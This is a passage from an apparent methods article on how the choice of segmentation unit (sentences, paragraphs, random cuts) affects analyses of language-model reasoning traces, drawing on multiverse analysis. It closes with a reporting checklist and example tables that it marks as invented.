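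Their main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but very few were statistically significant. For the third step, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and recalculated the curve after each shuffle. The doubt study could do the same by shuffling the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among its traces and repeating the analysis under every segmentation.

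Neither method requires researchers to average results from good and poor choices, though Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p values as a possible first summary. Both methods leave out choices that researchers can't defend. Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification only if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. A segmenter that cuts "3.5" at the decimal point isn't valid, and minimum lengths of 100 and 101 characters are duplicates. Matched random cuts also stay off the curve because they are a control that nobody proposes as a good way to divide a trace.

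Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman raise a harder problem in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, which is that different specifications may answer different questions. In one case they describe, a critic reanalysed a multiverse after choosing a precise question. Many of the original models, including those that had produced much of the variation, no longer fitted that question. The same can happen with traces. A sentence's effect on the answer and a paragraph's effect on it are different quantities, so they can differ without either being wrong. This is less of a problem for the doubt study, which claims only that one group of traces expresses more doubt, because every unit can test that claim.

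In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) distinguish choices between equivalent options from choices that change what the analysis measures. Rohrer and colleagues report that Del Giudice and Gangestad advise running separate multiverse analyses when researchers are unsure which kind of choice they face. For traces, that could mean one set of results for rules meant to identify sentences and another for rules meant to identify semantic steps.

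Rohrer and colleagues also warn against an "illusion of probability". If seven of eight segmentations agree, the result doesn't have a 7/8 chance of being right, because all eight use the same traces and some of the segmentation rules are very similar. It is more useful to know which segmentation disagrees and why.

The other common objection is the extra work, and how serious it is depends on the experiment. For studies that only describe traces, a new segmentation takes seconds of computing if the labels are attached to exact words. In resampling studies, researchers can reuse their values from sentence ends wherever the new boundaries fall at the same points. Deletion experiments need new runs for each unit, but a subset of the traces may be enough. If coders label whole units, a new segmentation also needs new labels. In the 100 traces that Chen and colleagues split both ways, labelling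 sentences cost 1.63 times as much as labelling paragraphs. When there are too many specifications to run, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of them.

The objection is strongest for training, where every segmentation needs a new model. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trained a model with each of three segmenters. Training took 19 hours with fixed-length windows, 19 hours with a rule that combines text markers and length limits, and 35 hours with a language model as the segmenter. Scores on AIME 2024 were 58.7, 61.3 and 61.6, respectively. A team that can't do three full runs could compare segmenters on a smaller model first, though the result might not carry over to the larger one.

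### What to report

Readers need enough information to judge how much the unit matters and to divide the traces again themselves. A study should report:

- **Units per trace**, separately for each model and each group it compares, along with the traces it excluded and the traces that reached any cap. In one of Cochran's benchmarks, about half of Qwen's traces reached the cap of eight units, so their last unit contained all the remaining text.
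- **The estimate under every segmentation**, with the range and any change of sign or ranking.
- **A token-weighted version of the result**, since a large difference from the unweighted one means that short or long units are driving it.
- **The segmenter itself**, as code or as the full prompt with the name and version of the model. *Reasoning Jury* prints the exact pattern it searches for, and Pardinas and colleagues print their prompt.
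- **Character offsets**, which are the positions in the trace where each unit starts and ends.

Recording offsets matters most when a language model splits the traces, because the same prompt may produce different cuts the next time. Offsets take up little space, and anyone with the original traces can use them to recover the exact units, measure agreement with another segmenter or move the labels to new units. The study should state whether it counts characters or bytes, since the two differ for symbols such as "²".

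The two tables below show how the doubt study could report its results. **All the numbers are invented.** The study has 400 traces, half of them correct. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means more doubt in incorrect traces. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, except for random cuts, where they contain the middle 95% of 200 random versions and so reflect only where the cuts fall.

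| Segmentation | Units per trace | Doubtful units, correct traces | Doubtful units, incorrect traces | Gap | Token-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs (main analysis) | 60 | 16.0% | 20.6% | +4.6 (+2.0 to +7.2) | +5.0 |
| Sentences | 120 | 10.0% | 13.0% | +3.0 (+1.3 to +4.7) | +1.9 |
| Pairs, from paragraph 1 | 30 | 27.0% | 34.0% | +7.0 (+3.2 to +10.8) | +7.3 |
| Pairs, from paragraph 2 | 31 | 26.6% | 33.2% | +6.6 (+2.8 to +10.4) | +6.9 |
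| Random, matched to paragraphs | 60 | 17.6% | 22.8% | +5.2 (+4.9 to +5.5) | +5.5 |
| Random, matched to pairs | 30 | 29.2% | 37.0% | +7.8 (+7.3 to +8.3) | +8.0 |

The gap is positive in every row, so the claim holds, but the gap is more than twice as large with pairs as with sentences. The ratio between the two groups is much more stable. In the first four rows, the share of doubtful units is 1.25 to 1.30 times as high in incorrect traces as in correct ones, so the ratio would be the better headline figure.

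| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Doubt is more common in incorrect traces than in correct ones |
| Condition for failure | Any reasonable unit reverses the sign of the gap |
| Traces | 400, one per problem, from one model |
| Main unit | Paragraph, fixed after a pilot on 40 other traces |
| Segmenter | Cuts at every blank line; code published with the traces |
| Exclusions and caps | No exclusions, no cap |
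| Range of the gap, without random cuts | +3.0 to +7.0 by unit; +1.9 to +7.3 by token |
| Changes of sign | None for doubt; for plans, a secondary result, −0.5 with sentences and +0.7 with paragraphs |
| Scale effect, paragraphs to pairs | +2.6 |
| Boundary effect | −0.6 for paragraphs, −0.8 for pairs |
| Confidence intervals | 1,000 resamples of whole traces, with the same draws for every unit |
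| Offsets | Start and end of every unit, counted in characters |
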